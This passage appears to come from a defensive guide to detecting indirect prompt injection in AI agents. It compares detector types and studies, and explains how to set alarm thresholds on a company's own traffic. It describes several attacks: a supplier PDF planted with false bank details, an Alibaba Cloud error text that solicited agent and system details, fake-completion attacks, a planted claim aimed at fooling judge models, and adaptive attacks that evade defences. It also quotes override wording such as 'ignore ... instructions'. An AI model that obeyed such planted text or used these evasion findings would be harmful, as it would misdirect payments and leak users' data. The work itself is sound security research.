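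Microsoft's example is hypothetical, but a similar problem affected a real service in December 2026. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports on a developer who was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for managing rented servers. After about an hour of normal use, some queries returned an error containing 7,153 bytes of English text, in which the AI agent was asked for information that wasn't needed for the queries: the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

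The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity, and found it valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but that doesn't explain why a single request with the tool's identifying string triggered the text. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had sent the data.

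A valid certificate shows who sent a message, but not whether an agent should follow the instructions in it. A check of the source alone would have passed this text.

### What the first check can't see

A check on incoming documents would have missed both planted texts, because neither system stored them before the model read them. It misses most web pages and tool outputs for the same reason. A page can also change between visits, so an earlier clean scan is unreliable.

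Stored documents, like saved memories, need a check on the assembled text as well as on each piece, because harmless pieces can combine into an instruction. For example, a supplier's PDF might say that notices from its billing office replace the payment details on file, and a later email might be a billing office notice with a new account number.

Speed matters more here than at ingestion because a check may have to run after every tool call. In a task with 20 tool calls, a 0.05-second check adds one second in total, while a 1.6-second check adds 32 seconds.

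### Pattern rules

A pattern rule searches the text for a fixed phrase or a family of similar phrases, such as "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". It needs only the text and takes almost no compute. It misses any wording its pattern doesn't cover, and it flags harmless text that quotes an attack, such as a security bulletin.

Rules work better on text that has a fixed form. For example, software can remove the fragment of a web address, which is everything after the # sign, before the address enters the prompt, whatever the fragment contains. Some web applications use the fragment to decide what to display, so the browser should still receive the full address.

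Rules can also find the parts of a web page where attackers are likely to plant text. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to locate forms, user comments and messages, which have recognisable labels in the page's code. Pop-ups don't follow a standard format, and rules found only 1 per cent of them in a test on clean pages. GPT-4o found 65 per cent with a simple prompt and all of them with a detailed one.

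A statistical version of the pattern rule measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. It catches the strings of odd characters that attackers generate by computer, but it often misses attacks written in fluent sentences, which have normal perplexity. In one set of tests in *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a perplexity check missed 3 per cent of computer-generated attacks and between 41 and 78 per cent of attacks in ordinary language.

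### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as clean or injected. It scores a passage, and software raises an alarm if the score is high enough. These models are small, often with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, so they are fast. In tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, two widely used classifiers, from Meta and the security company Protect AI, each took about 0.05 seconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor.

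A classifier does badly on kinds of attack that were missing from its training examples. In the same tests, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 missed fewer than 2 per cent of attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions, but 99 per cent of "fake completion" attacks, which make the task look finished and then give the model a new one. Both kinds of attack carried the same forbidden requests.

The position of the planted text can also affect detection. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, tested an earlier version of Prompt-Guard on fake completion attacks. It caught 86 per cent of them when the text was in the middle of a document but only 40 per cent when it was at the beginning. Classifiers they trained on examples with the instruction always at the beginning or always at the end also did much worse on other positions.

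False alarms depend heavily on whether the classifier was trained on similar documents. Chen and colleagues trained three models on each of two question-answering document collections. The models wrongly flagged at most 0.2 per cent of clean documents from the collection they were trained on. On the other collection, the rate ranged from 0.4 to 27 per cent and was higher when the unfamiliar documents were less fluent. Training on a smaller share of injected documents reduced false alarms but reduced detection by more.

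A ready-made classifier will probably have trouble with a price list, because it is very different from fluent prose. A company can train or adjust the classifier on its own price lists, emails and tool outputs, with test instructions planted at the beginning, middle and end of each.

### A second language model as judge

A general language model can also act as the detector. Software gives it the text, preferably with the user's request, and prompts it to check whether the text contains an instruction that doesn't belong there. The model needs no special training and can output reasons for its decision, which helps the analyst who receives the alarm. But it is slower than a classifier, and can take several seconds when run on a company's own computer.

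Asking a model a yes-or-no question about whether a text contains injected instructions can produce many false positives. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried this with Mistral-7B, a small model, which wrongly flagged between 89 and 100 per cent of clean texts, depending on the type of task.

Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, tried to reduce false alarms by using three copies of a model. One argues that the text is an attack, another argues that it is harmless, and the third decides. They compared this method with a single judge on emails from a prompt injection contest and on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. With the Gemma model, the method lowered false alarms on the harmless prompts from the single judge's 42 per cent to 26 per cent, but raised missed attacks from 4 to 26 per cent. With a Llama model, it caught only 15 per cent of the attacks,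 compared with 60 per cent for the single judge. It may have missed so many because a harmless explanation is easy to invent for most planted text.

More specific questions and more context help detection. Wang, Liu and colleagues' system first picks out the parts of a web page that attackers often use, then asks GPT-4o a series of questions about each: whether it duplicates something already on the page, whether it pressures or misleads the reader, and whether it asks for sensitive data without a good reason. The system also gives GPT-4o the surrounding page, because a form that asks for a home address makes sense at a shop's checkout but not below a news article.

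In a test with planted forms and duplicated page elements, the judge missed 1 per cent of the injected pages and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones when given the surrounding page. Without that context, both figures rose to about 50 per cent. Results were slightly better when software first removed menus, scripts and unrelated comments, which also cut the text to one-eleventh of its length and the checking time to about a sixth.

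The system examines parts of a page selected based on five known attacks, and the injected pages in the tests came from the same five. These parts include forms, pop-ups and comments but not ordinary paragraphs, so an instruction in the body of an article might never reach the judge.

Some judges also look at the agent's response. The judge in *AgentWatcher* (2026) reads the outside text together with the response, and treats an invalid answer or an extra task as a sign of injection. This can reveal an instruction that looks harmless until the model follows it, but it could produce a false alarm when the agent makes a mistake. The check also has to finish before any proposed action takes effect.

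Every judge has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can use that text to target the judge too. A planted line might state that a security team has already approved the document. The judge should therefore have no tools, and software should accept only a verdict in a fixed format.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test makes use of a model's tendency to follow planted text. Software gives a separate test model a simple instruction of its own, followed by the text under examination, and checks whether the model still carries out the instruction:

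1. Software generates a random string that the attacker can't know, such as DGDSGHN.
2. It tells the test model to repeat the string once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the text.
3. If the string appears in the answer, the text passes. If it doesn't, something in the text has probably distracted the model, and software raises an alarm.

The test doesn't need a list of attack phrases. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it took about 1.6 seconds on an older graphics processor, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. Using a smaller model for the test cut its time to 0.7 seconds.

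With an ordinary test model, the method wrongly flagged up to 10 per cent of clean texts and missed one strong attack up to 21 per cent of the time. An attack can go undetected when the test model ignores the injected instruction and returns the string, even though the main model would follow that instruction. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their test model to follow injected instructions more readily. In each round, software searched for wording that would hijack the main model while the test model still returned the string, then trained the test model to omit the string after reading that wording and return it after reading clean text. Training took about three hours and cost less than a dollar in rented computing time. The resulting detector, DataSentinel, made almost no errors on the standard attacks.

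Those tests used texts such as short messages and news extracts. A web page is full of harmless instructions, such as "click to continue" and "enter your email", which may distract a model trained to be distractible. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on five sets of clean web pages, it flagged every page in three of the sets. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that it flagged 37 to 40 per cent of ordinary requests to a recipe assistant, which they attribute to the instructions in those requests. The test is therefore better suited to data that shouldn't contain instructions, such as a table of prices, than to emails and web pages.

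This check also depends on the attacker giving an instruction. A false account number doesn't stop the test model from repeating the seven letters, so the check misses it. Liu and colleagues found a related weakness when the attacker wanted the assistant to do the same kind of task as the user did. If the assistant's job is to judge whether a review is positive, the attacker can word the review to mislead the assistant without giving it a new task.

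### Reading the model's internal activity

The detectors described so far examine text or a model's answer. Others measure what happens inside the main model as it reads. They don't need a second model, but they need access to the main model's internal values. A company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have that access, so these methods mainly suit models that a company runs on its own systems.

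One method measures attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the model's next step. An injected instruction can draw attention away from the original one, and a detector called AttentionTracker measures this shift in selected parts of the model. In Wang, Xiao and colleagues' tests, each check took 1.6 seconds. The detector worked well with a Llama model but missed more than 20 per cent of some attacks with a Qwen model, so a company has to retest the detector whenever it changes models.

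PVDetector reads activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. It is for agents with a single purpose and a written policy on which requests they may answer. It works because the activations still partly reflect that a request breaks the policy, even when an attack gets the model to answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a recipe assistant under attack produced a reply that described recycling as outside its original scope, then explained why people should recycle.

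The detector measures this reaction in five steps:

1. The developer prepares 30 pairs of requests. One request in each pair breaks the policy and the other complies with it. For the recipe assistant, a pair might be "Provide one reason why people should recycle" and "How to make a cake".
2. Software runs each request through the model with the agent's system prompt. At every layer it records the activations at the last token, which form a list of numbers, *h*.
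3. At each layer, it subtracts the activations for the permitted request from those for the forbidden one, then averages the 30 differences. The result, *v*, is a direction that represents "this breaks the policy".
4. For a new request, it calculates (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖, which measures how far the activations lie in that direction. It uses only the layers where the two kinds of request differ at least as much as they do in the last layer.
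5. It combines these scores and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on 100 harmless requests so that it flagged at most one of them.

When the researchers converted the directions into words, the closest matches included "sorry", "unable", "outside" and "irrelevant", which suggests that the directions reflect refusal and policy violations. With the recipe assistant running on three models, PVDetector missed at most 0.3 per cent of each type of attack and wrongly flagged between 0.3 and 2.7 per cent of harmless requests. It took only about 0.11 seconds, because it uses activations that the model computes anyway.

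These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. The researchers kept only the harmless requests that the assistant had accepted and the forbidden requests that it had refused when no attack was present. This removed many of the borderline cases, where a detector is most likely to make mistakes. The direction is also specific to one agent. When the researchers used a travel planner's direction to protect the recipe assistant on a Llama model, PVDetector missed 27 per cent of one type of attack.

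More importantly for indirect injection, the attackers in these tests were users who submitted forbidden requests, and nobody planted instructions in a document that an honest user had asked about. The purchasing assistant would be a difficult case because the buyer's question and drafting a payment change are both permitted. PVDetector might be more useful for an assistant that may look up prices but never change records. In a similar test, an agent monitoring a factory production line was allowed to read data but not modify it. PVDetector caught every attempt to make the agent modify data, with false alarms on 3.7 per cent of permitted requests.

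### Trial runs with a tool output

A trial run shows the text to a model and observes what the model tries to do. CheckTool, which Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, designed for agents, runs whenever a tool returns a result:

1. Software shows the tool output to a language model and watches whether the model asks to call another tool.
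2. If it doesn't, the software passes the output to the agent.
3. If it does, the software can reject the output. Alternatively, it names the tool that the model tried to call and asks the model to remove the words that caused this. It then gives the agent the cleaned text.

The software has to intercept the tool call during the trial without executing it, or the test itself could send an email or change a record. Checking each tool output takes at least one extra call to a language model, and cleaning it takes another.

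The researchers combined CheckTool with a step that limits how much text reaches the agent. Before using a tool, the agent's model specifies what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. A model then extracts only that data from the result. If the agent needs an email address, for example, it doesn't receive the comments field in the same contact record, where an attacker may have hidden an instruction. This step would probably have protected an agent from Alibaba Cloud's message, because an agent requesting a list of servers doesn't need a long passage of English. The step helps less when the agent needs a whole email or article, so the researchers added CheckTool.

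They tested the combination on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which tools return planted instructions. With no defence, the strongest attack succeeded in 22 to 30 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A trained classifier reduced this to 4 to 6 per cent, and the two steps together reduced it to about 0.5 per cent or less.

 The protection made the agents less useful, as the share of tasks they completed when there was no attack shows:

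| Model | No defence | CheckTool alone | Both steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 54% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 33% | 29% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 42% | 45% |

Qwen3 completed the most tasks without a defence, but its task completion also dropped the most with CheckTool. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3's longer reasoning, which led it to mistake normal data for a trigger and remove information that the agent needed. Ordinary business text often calls for an action. For example, an email that says "please book the room for Thursday" could trigger the calendar tool during the trial, even if the user wants the agent to act on it.

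CheckTool also misses a kind of attack that matters for the purchasing assistant. Yu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds a planted sentence that gives the attacker's address instead. The sentence triggers no tool call during the trial, so it passes the check, and the agent sends the requested payment to the attacker.

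### Finding and removing the planted part

When a detector flags a whole document, the software must either discard useful text or let the attack through. Software that can find the planted text can remove it and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in a paper at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

The first method splits the document into sentences, runs a classifier on each one, deletes the flagged sentences and joins the rest. The second trains a model to copy out the injected instruction, which software then deletes from the document. The researchers tested both on 900 documents with planted advertising, propaganda and phishing instructions, such as a command to tell people to click a link. They used five styles of attack and put the instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the document.

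The table shows the lowest and highest removal rates across the five styles, using versions of the same small model, Qwen2-1.5B, for both methods.

| Position of the instruction | Sentence by sentence | Copy out and delete |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beginning | 96–98% | 62–94% |
| Middle | 95–98% | 42–91% |
| End | 97–99% | 95–100% |

Checking sentence by sentence was more reliable overall. The second method did well only at the end of a document, although that is where planted instructions work best. Neither method noticeably reduced the accuracy of answers to questions about clean documents, even when the detector raised false alarms.

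A classifier that classifies whole documents accurately may be less accurate on single sentences. The most accurate document classifier in the study, a DeBERTa model, removed only 80 per cent of fake completion attacks placed at the beginning of a document when it checked the text sentence by sentence. A team should therefore test its detector on text of the length it will check in practice.

Checking pieces separately also fails when an attacker spreads an instruction over several of them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, deal with this by checking groups of pieces:

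1. Software divides each sentence wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next.
2. A detector checks the text from the beginning up to different points and finds the earliest piece at which the text becomes suspicious. By halving the range each time, it can find that piece among 64 in about six checks.
3. The software sets the piece aside and repeats the search until the remaining text passes.
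4. It then examines the text after each flagged piece, because attackers often follow an instruction with data for the model to use. If including this text makes the rest of the document harder for a small language model to predict, the software marks it as planted too.

The last step matters because an instruction detector would miss the attacker's data. In the purchasing example, software might delete the command to AI systems but leave the false account number, and the passage would then look clean. Even the prediction test might miss it, since bank details are normal in a supplier's document.

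Removal is therefore safest when the task doesn't need the suspicious material. The buyer who asks about delivery times doesn't need a paragraph about bank accounts, so the software can leave out the whole passage and answer from the other two. It should keep the original, with the removed part marked, for whoever investigates the alarm.

### The supplier PDF at the prompt boundary

On day 9, the software retrieves the attacker's passage in response to the question about delivery times. The table shows how each kind of detector would probably respond to that passage and to a version of it that gives the new bank details without any command.

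| Detector | What it examines | Passage with a hidden command | Passage with only false bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Wording | Caught only if the wording is on the list | Passes |
| Small trained classifier | Resemblance to known attacks | Probably caught, if the classifier has trained on similar documents | Passes |
| Second model as judge | Meaning of the passage, and the buyer's question if the software supplies it | Probably caught | May seem out of place on day 9, but not on day 16, when the clerk asks about the account |
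| Known-answer test | Whether the passage distracts a test model | Caught if the test model follows the command and loses the string | Passes |
| Attention reading | Whether the command draws attention away from the buyer's question | Possibly caught, if the company has access to the model's internals | Passes |
| PVDetector | Whether the request breaks the assistant's policy | Probably passes, because payment drafts are part of the assistant's job | Passes |
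| CheckTool | Whether the passage triggers a tool call | Caught if the model tries to draft the payment change | Passes, because it triggers no call |

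## Measuring a detector and choosing its alarm threshold

The alarm threshold is the score at which a detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. Developers usually publish results for one threshold on one collection of test texts, and a company may get very different results on its own data.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 tool outputs a day, and 10 of those outputs contain injected content. A detector flags 9 of the 10, so its recall is 90 per cent. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless outputs, so its false positive rate is 1 per cent. Staff receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which 9 are real. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is about 0.9 per cent.

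The general formula combines recall *r* and the false positive rate *f* with the base rate *b*, which is the share of all outputs that are attacks:

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate *f* matters far more than the recall *r*. In this example, perfect recall would add one real alarm a day, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would remove 990 false alarms a day.

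| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that a task involves 20 tool outputs and that any alarm stops the task. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the chance that all 20 harmless outputs pass is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent, so 18 per cent of harmless tasks stop. This calculation treats errors as independent, but real errors tend to cluster. For example, if a detector always flags one tool's confirmation message, every task that uses that tool stops, while other tasks continue.

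Attackers also benefit from making many attempts. If 20 attacks each independently have a 10 per cent chance of getting past the detector, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one does.

A detector's precision is higher on test collections than on real traffic because the collections contain a much larger share of attacks. On a collection that is half attacks, the detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate has a precision of 99 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 per cent accurate on this company's traffic, where one text in 10,000 is an attack.

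### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

The best evidence on false alarms inside agents comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which tested fifteen detectors and two general language models acting as judges. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of simulated agent tasks that come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker and saved the results. This gave 339 outputs from AgentDojo's office, travel and banking tasks and 1,533 from τ-bench's customer service tasks for a shop and an airline.

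Liu produced injected outputs by planting attacks in the simulated data and rerunning the same calls. Any output that differed from its clean version counted as injected. Liu also used BIPIA, an older test collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

The table gives results for eight of the detectors. The false positive rates are for each detector's default threshold. Recall is for a threshold that Liu adjusted for each collection so that the detector flagged 1 per cent of that collection's harmless texts.

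| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
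| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82% | 100% | 38% |

False positive rates ranged from zero to over 90 per cent, and the flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard, for instance, gave its highest score to the message "Password updated." If any alarm stopped the task, PIGuard would have stopped 60 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks and ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69 per cent, although these tasks averaged only three or four tool outputs each.

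False positive rates on ordinary writing didn't predict the rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of business emails, so a team that tested it only on prose wouldn't have expected its high rate on tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18 per cent of ordinary text and almost no tool outputs. A detector's rate on one set of agent tasks predicted its rate on the other set much better.

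A low false positive rate is of little use if the detector also has low recall. Qualifire Sentinel and Wolf Defender both raised no false alarms on τ-bench at their default thresholds. When Liu allowed each a 1 per cent false positive rate, Wolf Defender caught 91 per cent of the attacks and Qualifire Sentinel caught 22 per cent. A team that judged them only by the number of user complaints would have rated them equally.

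A detector that raises no alarms on *n* independent harmless texts could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 339 outputs, that upper limit is 0.9 per cent, or almost 900 false alarms a day for the company with 100,000 outputs. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 harmless outputs with no alarms.

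### Why recall on one collection doesn't predict recall on another

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which likely explains the difference. The BIPIA attacks in Liu's main test came from the same source as those inputs and were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables, though the attacks themselves were not in the training data.

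Training on an attack's wording helped detectors much less than training on attacks embedded in documents and tool responses. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not within tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52 per cent of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 56 per cent of those with one of the other nine. Horizon-Labs had the best recall on both sets of agent tasks. Liu found none of the attacks from those tasks in its training data, but its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions.

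Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the same problem with a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The study used 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total. Researchers usually mix all the datasets, train the classifier on one part and test it on the rest. Fomin instead trained it on 17 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

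Fomin tested a classifier that used a Llama model. In the usual test, it had a 99.6 per cent chance of scoring a random attack higher than a random harmless text. When Fomin left whole datasets out of training, the chance fell to 91.2 per cent, which means the classifier put the pair in the wrong order about 22 times as often. Three other models also did worse under this second test, and seven standard remedies barely changed the result.

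This may be partly because most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can do well by learning that anything resembling the business emails in one dataset is harmless. That shortcut would be dangerous in an email assistant, where the attacks look like business emails too.

Fomin also tested three ready-made systems at their default settings. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37 per cent of the indirect attacks, Meta's general safety classifier, Llama Guard, caught 27 per cent, and a small Llama model acting as judge caught 7 per cent. Fomin's own classifier caught 53 to 67 per cent on datasets it hadn't trained on, depending on the threshold, with false positive rates of 3.7 to 6.8 per cent across all the harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 did better in Liu's tests on agent tasks, but those tests used a threshold chosen for each collection and attacks with more explicit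 commands.

The Llama judge's result reflects its prompt as much as the model. Fomin tried four prompts on a smaller selection, and recall on indirect attacks ranged from 11 to 93 per cent. The judge reached 93 per cent when prompted to act as a security analyst, but it also flagged 19 per cent of all harmless texts and 91 per cent of BIPIA's harmless emails. A team that rewords its judge's prompt therefore has to measure everything again.

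A detector's score can drop on later data, just as it can on data from a new source. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector trained to predict which emails would make an assistant call a tool. The data were more than 460,000 entries from a Microsoft contest in which people attacked an email assistant over two phases. Results are given as F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *r* as 2*Pr*/(*P* + *r*) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. F1 was 0.53 when the two phases were mixed before the data were split, and 0.08 when the detector was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. Successful tool calls were rarer in the second phase, which by itself lowers F1. Using the best threshold for that phase raised F1 only to 0.14.

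### Harmless text about security

Emails from an IT department, security bulletins and instructions for staff all share vocabulary with attacks. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts of this kind from public datasets and wrote another 600. Their best detector had an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test data, but it flagged 31 per cent of the public prompts and 48 per cent of the ones they wrote. These prompts are a stress test, so the figures don't estimate how often the detector would flag a company's normal traffic.

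One detector failed in different ways on programming and legal text. Its recall dropped to 44 per cent on attacks phrased in the language of programming, though it rarely flagged harmless code. On legal text, it caught almost every attack but flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages, with large differences between training runs. An average over several subjects would hide both problems.

Training a detector on harmless text that resembles attacks can reduce false alarms. Hashmi and colleagues used NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless prompts containing suspicious words. A detector trained without these prompts flagged 65 per cent of them. After they added some to the training data, it flagged 0.6 per cent of those they had held back, and F1 on BIPIA fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

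This success may not extend to other harmless text, because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. Shire and Kim also trained detectors on harmless examples that resembled attacks. False alarms almost disappeared on prompts they had written themselves but remained common on public prompts. A company is therefore better off training on its own wrongly flagged documents than on someone else's collection.

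### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold may not reduce false alarms enough while keeping detection accurate. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on three detectors, training the two neural ones five times each. No threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10 per cent of the public security prompts. The lowest average false positive rate they could reach with the required F1 was 23 per cent.

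In one training run of their best detector, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would remove few false alarms, because 32 per cent of the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9. Another 63 per cent scored below 0.1, and few scored in between.

The threshold that gave the best F1 also varied between copies of the same detector, from 0.01 to 0.90 across the five training runs, although the resulting performance was similar. A company that installs a retrained version of its detector but keeps the old threshold could get a very different number of alarms.

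In other cases, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss most attacks. Hashmi and colleagues built a system that combines a text detector with separate models for the stages of an email attack. At a threshold suited to human review, it caught all 1,272 attacks in a collection from NVIDIA and falsely flagged 27 per cent of the NotInject prompts. A stricter threshold reduced those false alarms to 1.8 per cent and recall to 12 per cent. Another version also compared the user's request with the email. At the strict threshold, it had the best average F1 but caught only 2.3 per cent of the NVIDIA attacks.

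GPT-4.1 mini, a general model used as a judge, did much better on that collection. It caught 75 per cent of the attacks and flagged 1.5 per cent of the NotInject prompts. Fomin's results show how much a judge can vary, but the comparison suggests that changing the detector can help more than adjusting its threshold.

Lowering the false positive rate can also reduce detection of one kind of attack much more than another. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested AttentionTracker, the detector that measures shifts in a model's attention, against two automated attacks. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, it caught 87 per cent of the first attack and 69 per cent of the second. At 1.4 per cent, it caught 66 per cent of the first and none of the second.

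### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Testing a detector on a fixed collection of attacks measures its recall against an attacker who never adapts, but real attackers can learn from failure. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of the versions of an attack. An attacker who can find out which versions fail will stop using them, so most of their later attacks will come from the 10 per cent it misses. The detector's recall against that attacker could be close to zero, even though neither the detector nor its threshold has changed.

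Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks. They first prepared the attacks against a model with no defence and tried them with each defence switched on. They then prepared new attacks with each defence already in place. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the original ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence.

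One defence asked Gemini to judge whether an injection had occurred. The most successful unadapted attack got past it 44 per cent of the time, and the most successful adapted one 66 per cent. Another defence compared the user's request with the model's response without reading the planted text. No attack, adapted or not, got past it more than 3 per cent of the time. An attacker has less influence over a check that doesn't read the attacker's words, although these attacks all had the same simple aim of copying a passport number into a calendar entry.

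Attacks adapted to a defence can do worse than unadapted ones. Against a classifier that compared the retrieved text with the model's response, the best unadapted attack succeeded 68 per cent of the time and the best adapted one 15 per cent. The researchers suspect that a weak defence can still disrupt the automated search for better attacks. A team should run both kinds of test and plan for the higher success rate.

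Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, and a large set of old attacks that had succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18 per cent of the time against 2.5. When the researchers prepared new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, one succeeded 95 per cent of the time in the calendar test. The two tests used different tools, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but testing with the old attacks alone would have made the model seem much more resistant than it was.

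Liu, Fomin, and Shire and Kim all used fixed attacks, so their recall figures are best read as upper limits on recall against a determined attacker, who would adapt to the detector. Their false positive rates don't have this problem, because attackers don't alter harmless documents to evade the detector.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

A large number of test attacks can also mislead if they are all alike. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two automated tools that search for attacks on an agent. PISmith broke 69 per cent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks on a small Qwen model. RL-Hammer broke 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

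The researchers then retrained the model to resist one collection or the other and tested it against three new kinds of attack. The most effective new attack succeeded on 47.5 per cent of the test tasks after training on the larger collection, compared with 27.5 per cent after training on the smaller one. The larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

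The test was small. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (*Help Net Security*) that these percentages are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. He and colleagues think both tools found a few techniques that worked and kept rewording them. Their measure of variety supports this, as later attacks in each collection added little that was new.

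They trained agents rather than detectors, but repetition distorts a detector's test results in a similar way. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test attacks use one technique and 10 use each of five others. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the common technique and 20 per cent of the rest has an overall recall of 95 per cent. Averaged over the six techniques, its recall is 33 per cent, and an attacker will choose one of the five it usually misses.

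Test attacks should also vary in their aims. When Liu sorted the BIPIA attacks by aim, the hardest to detect were those that asked the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93 per cent of these. The next best detector caught 39 per cent, and no other caught more than 20 per cent.

### Choosing a threshold on the company's own traffic

A company can't copy a threshold from a published test, but it can set one with its own data:

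1. Save several weeks of tool outputs from every tool, in exactly the form the detector will receive them. Have somebody read the highest-scoring ones before treating the set as harmless.
2. Divide the outputs by date. Use the earlier ones to set the threshold and the later ones to check it.
3. Plant test attacks in copies of the outputs, in the fields that outsiders can write to. Use several techniques and aims, and avoid collections that the detector's developer used for training. Keep the copies away from the live system.
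4. Decide how many false alarms a day staff can review and how many harmless tasks may stop. Convert both limits into false positive rates and use the lower one.
5. Find the lowest threshold that stays within this limit on the earlier outputs.
6. Measure recall at that threshold, separately for each technique and each tool.
7. Repeat the measurements on the later outputs. Then run the detector on live traffic for a couple of weeks, recording its alarms without letting them stop anything.

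The reading in step 1 matters because a real attack hidden among the "harmless" outputs would probably score high. The team would then raise the threshold to avoid flagging it, and the detector would miss the next one like it.

Suppose the company with 100,000 outputs a day can review 20 false alarms a day. Its false-alarm rate can then be at most 0.02 per cent, which would stop about 0.4 per cent of 20-output tasks. If it has saved 50,000 harmless outputs, it sets the threshold just above their eleventh-highest score, so that 10 of them, or 0.02 per cent, raise an alarm. Because this estimate relies on only 10 outputs, the true rate could plausibly produce from about 10 to 37 false alarms a day, which is why the trial on live traffic is necessary.

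A smaller company can tolerate a higher false positive rate. If its purchasing assistant reads 2,000 outputs a day, a rate of 1 per cent produces 20 false alarms a day. With one attack a month, that is about 600 false alarms for each real one, but the daily workload is manageable. If every alarm stopped the work, however, false alarms would stop 18 per cent of tasks in which the assistant reads 20 outputs. The company could therefore use two thresholds, a low one that sends an output to a reviewer and a high one that also stops the task.

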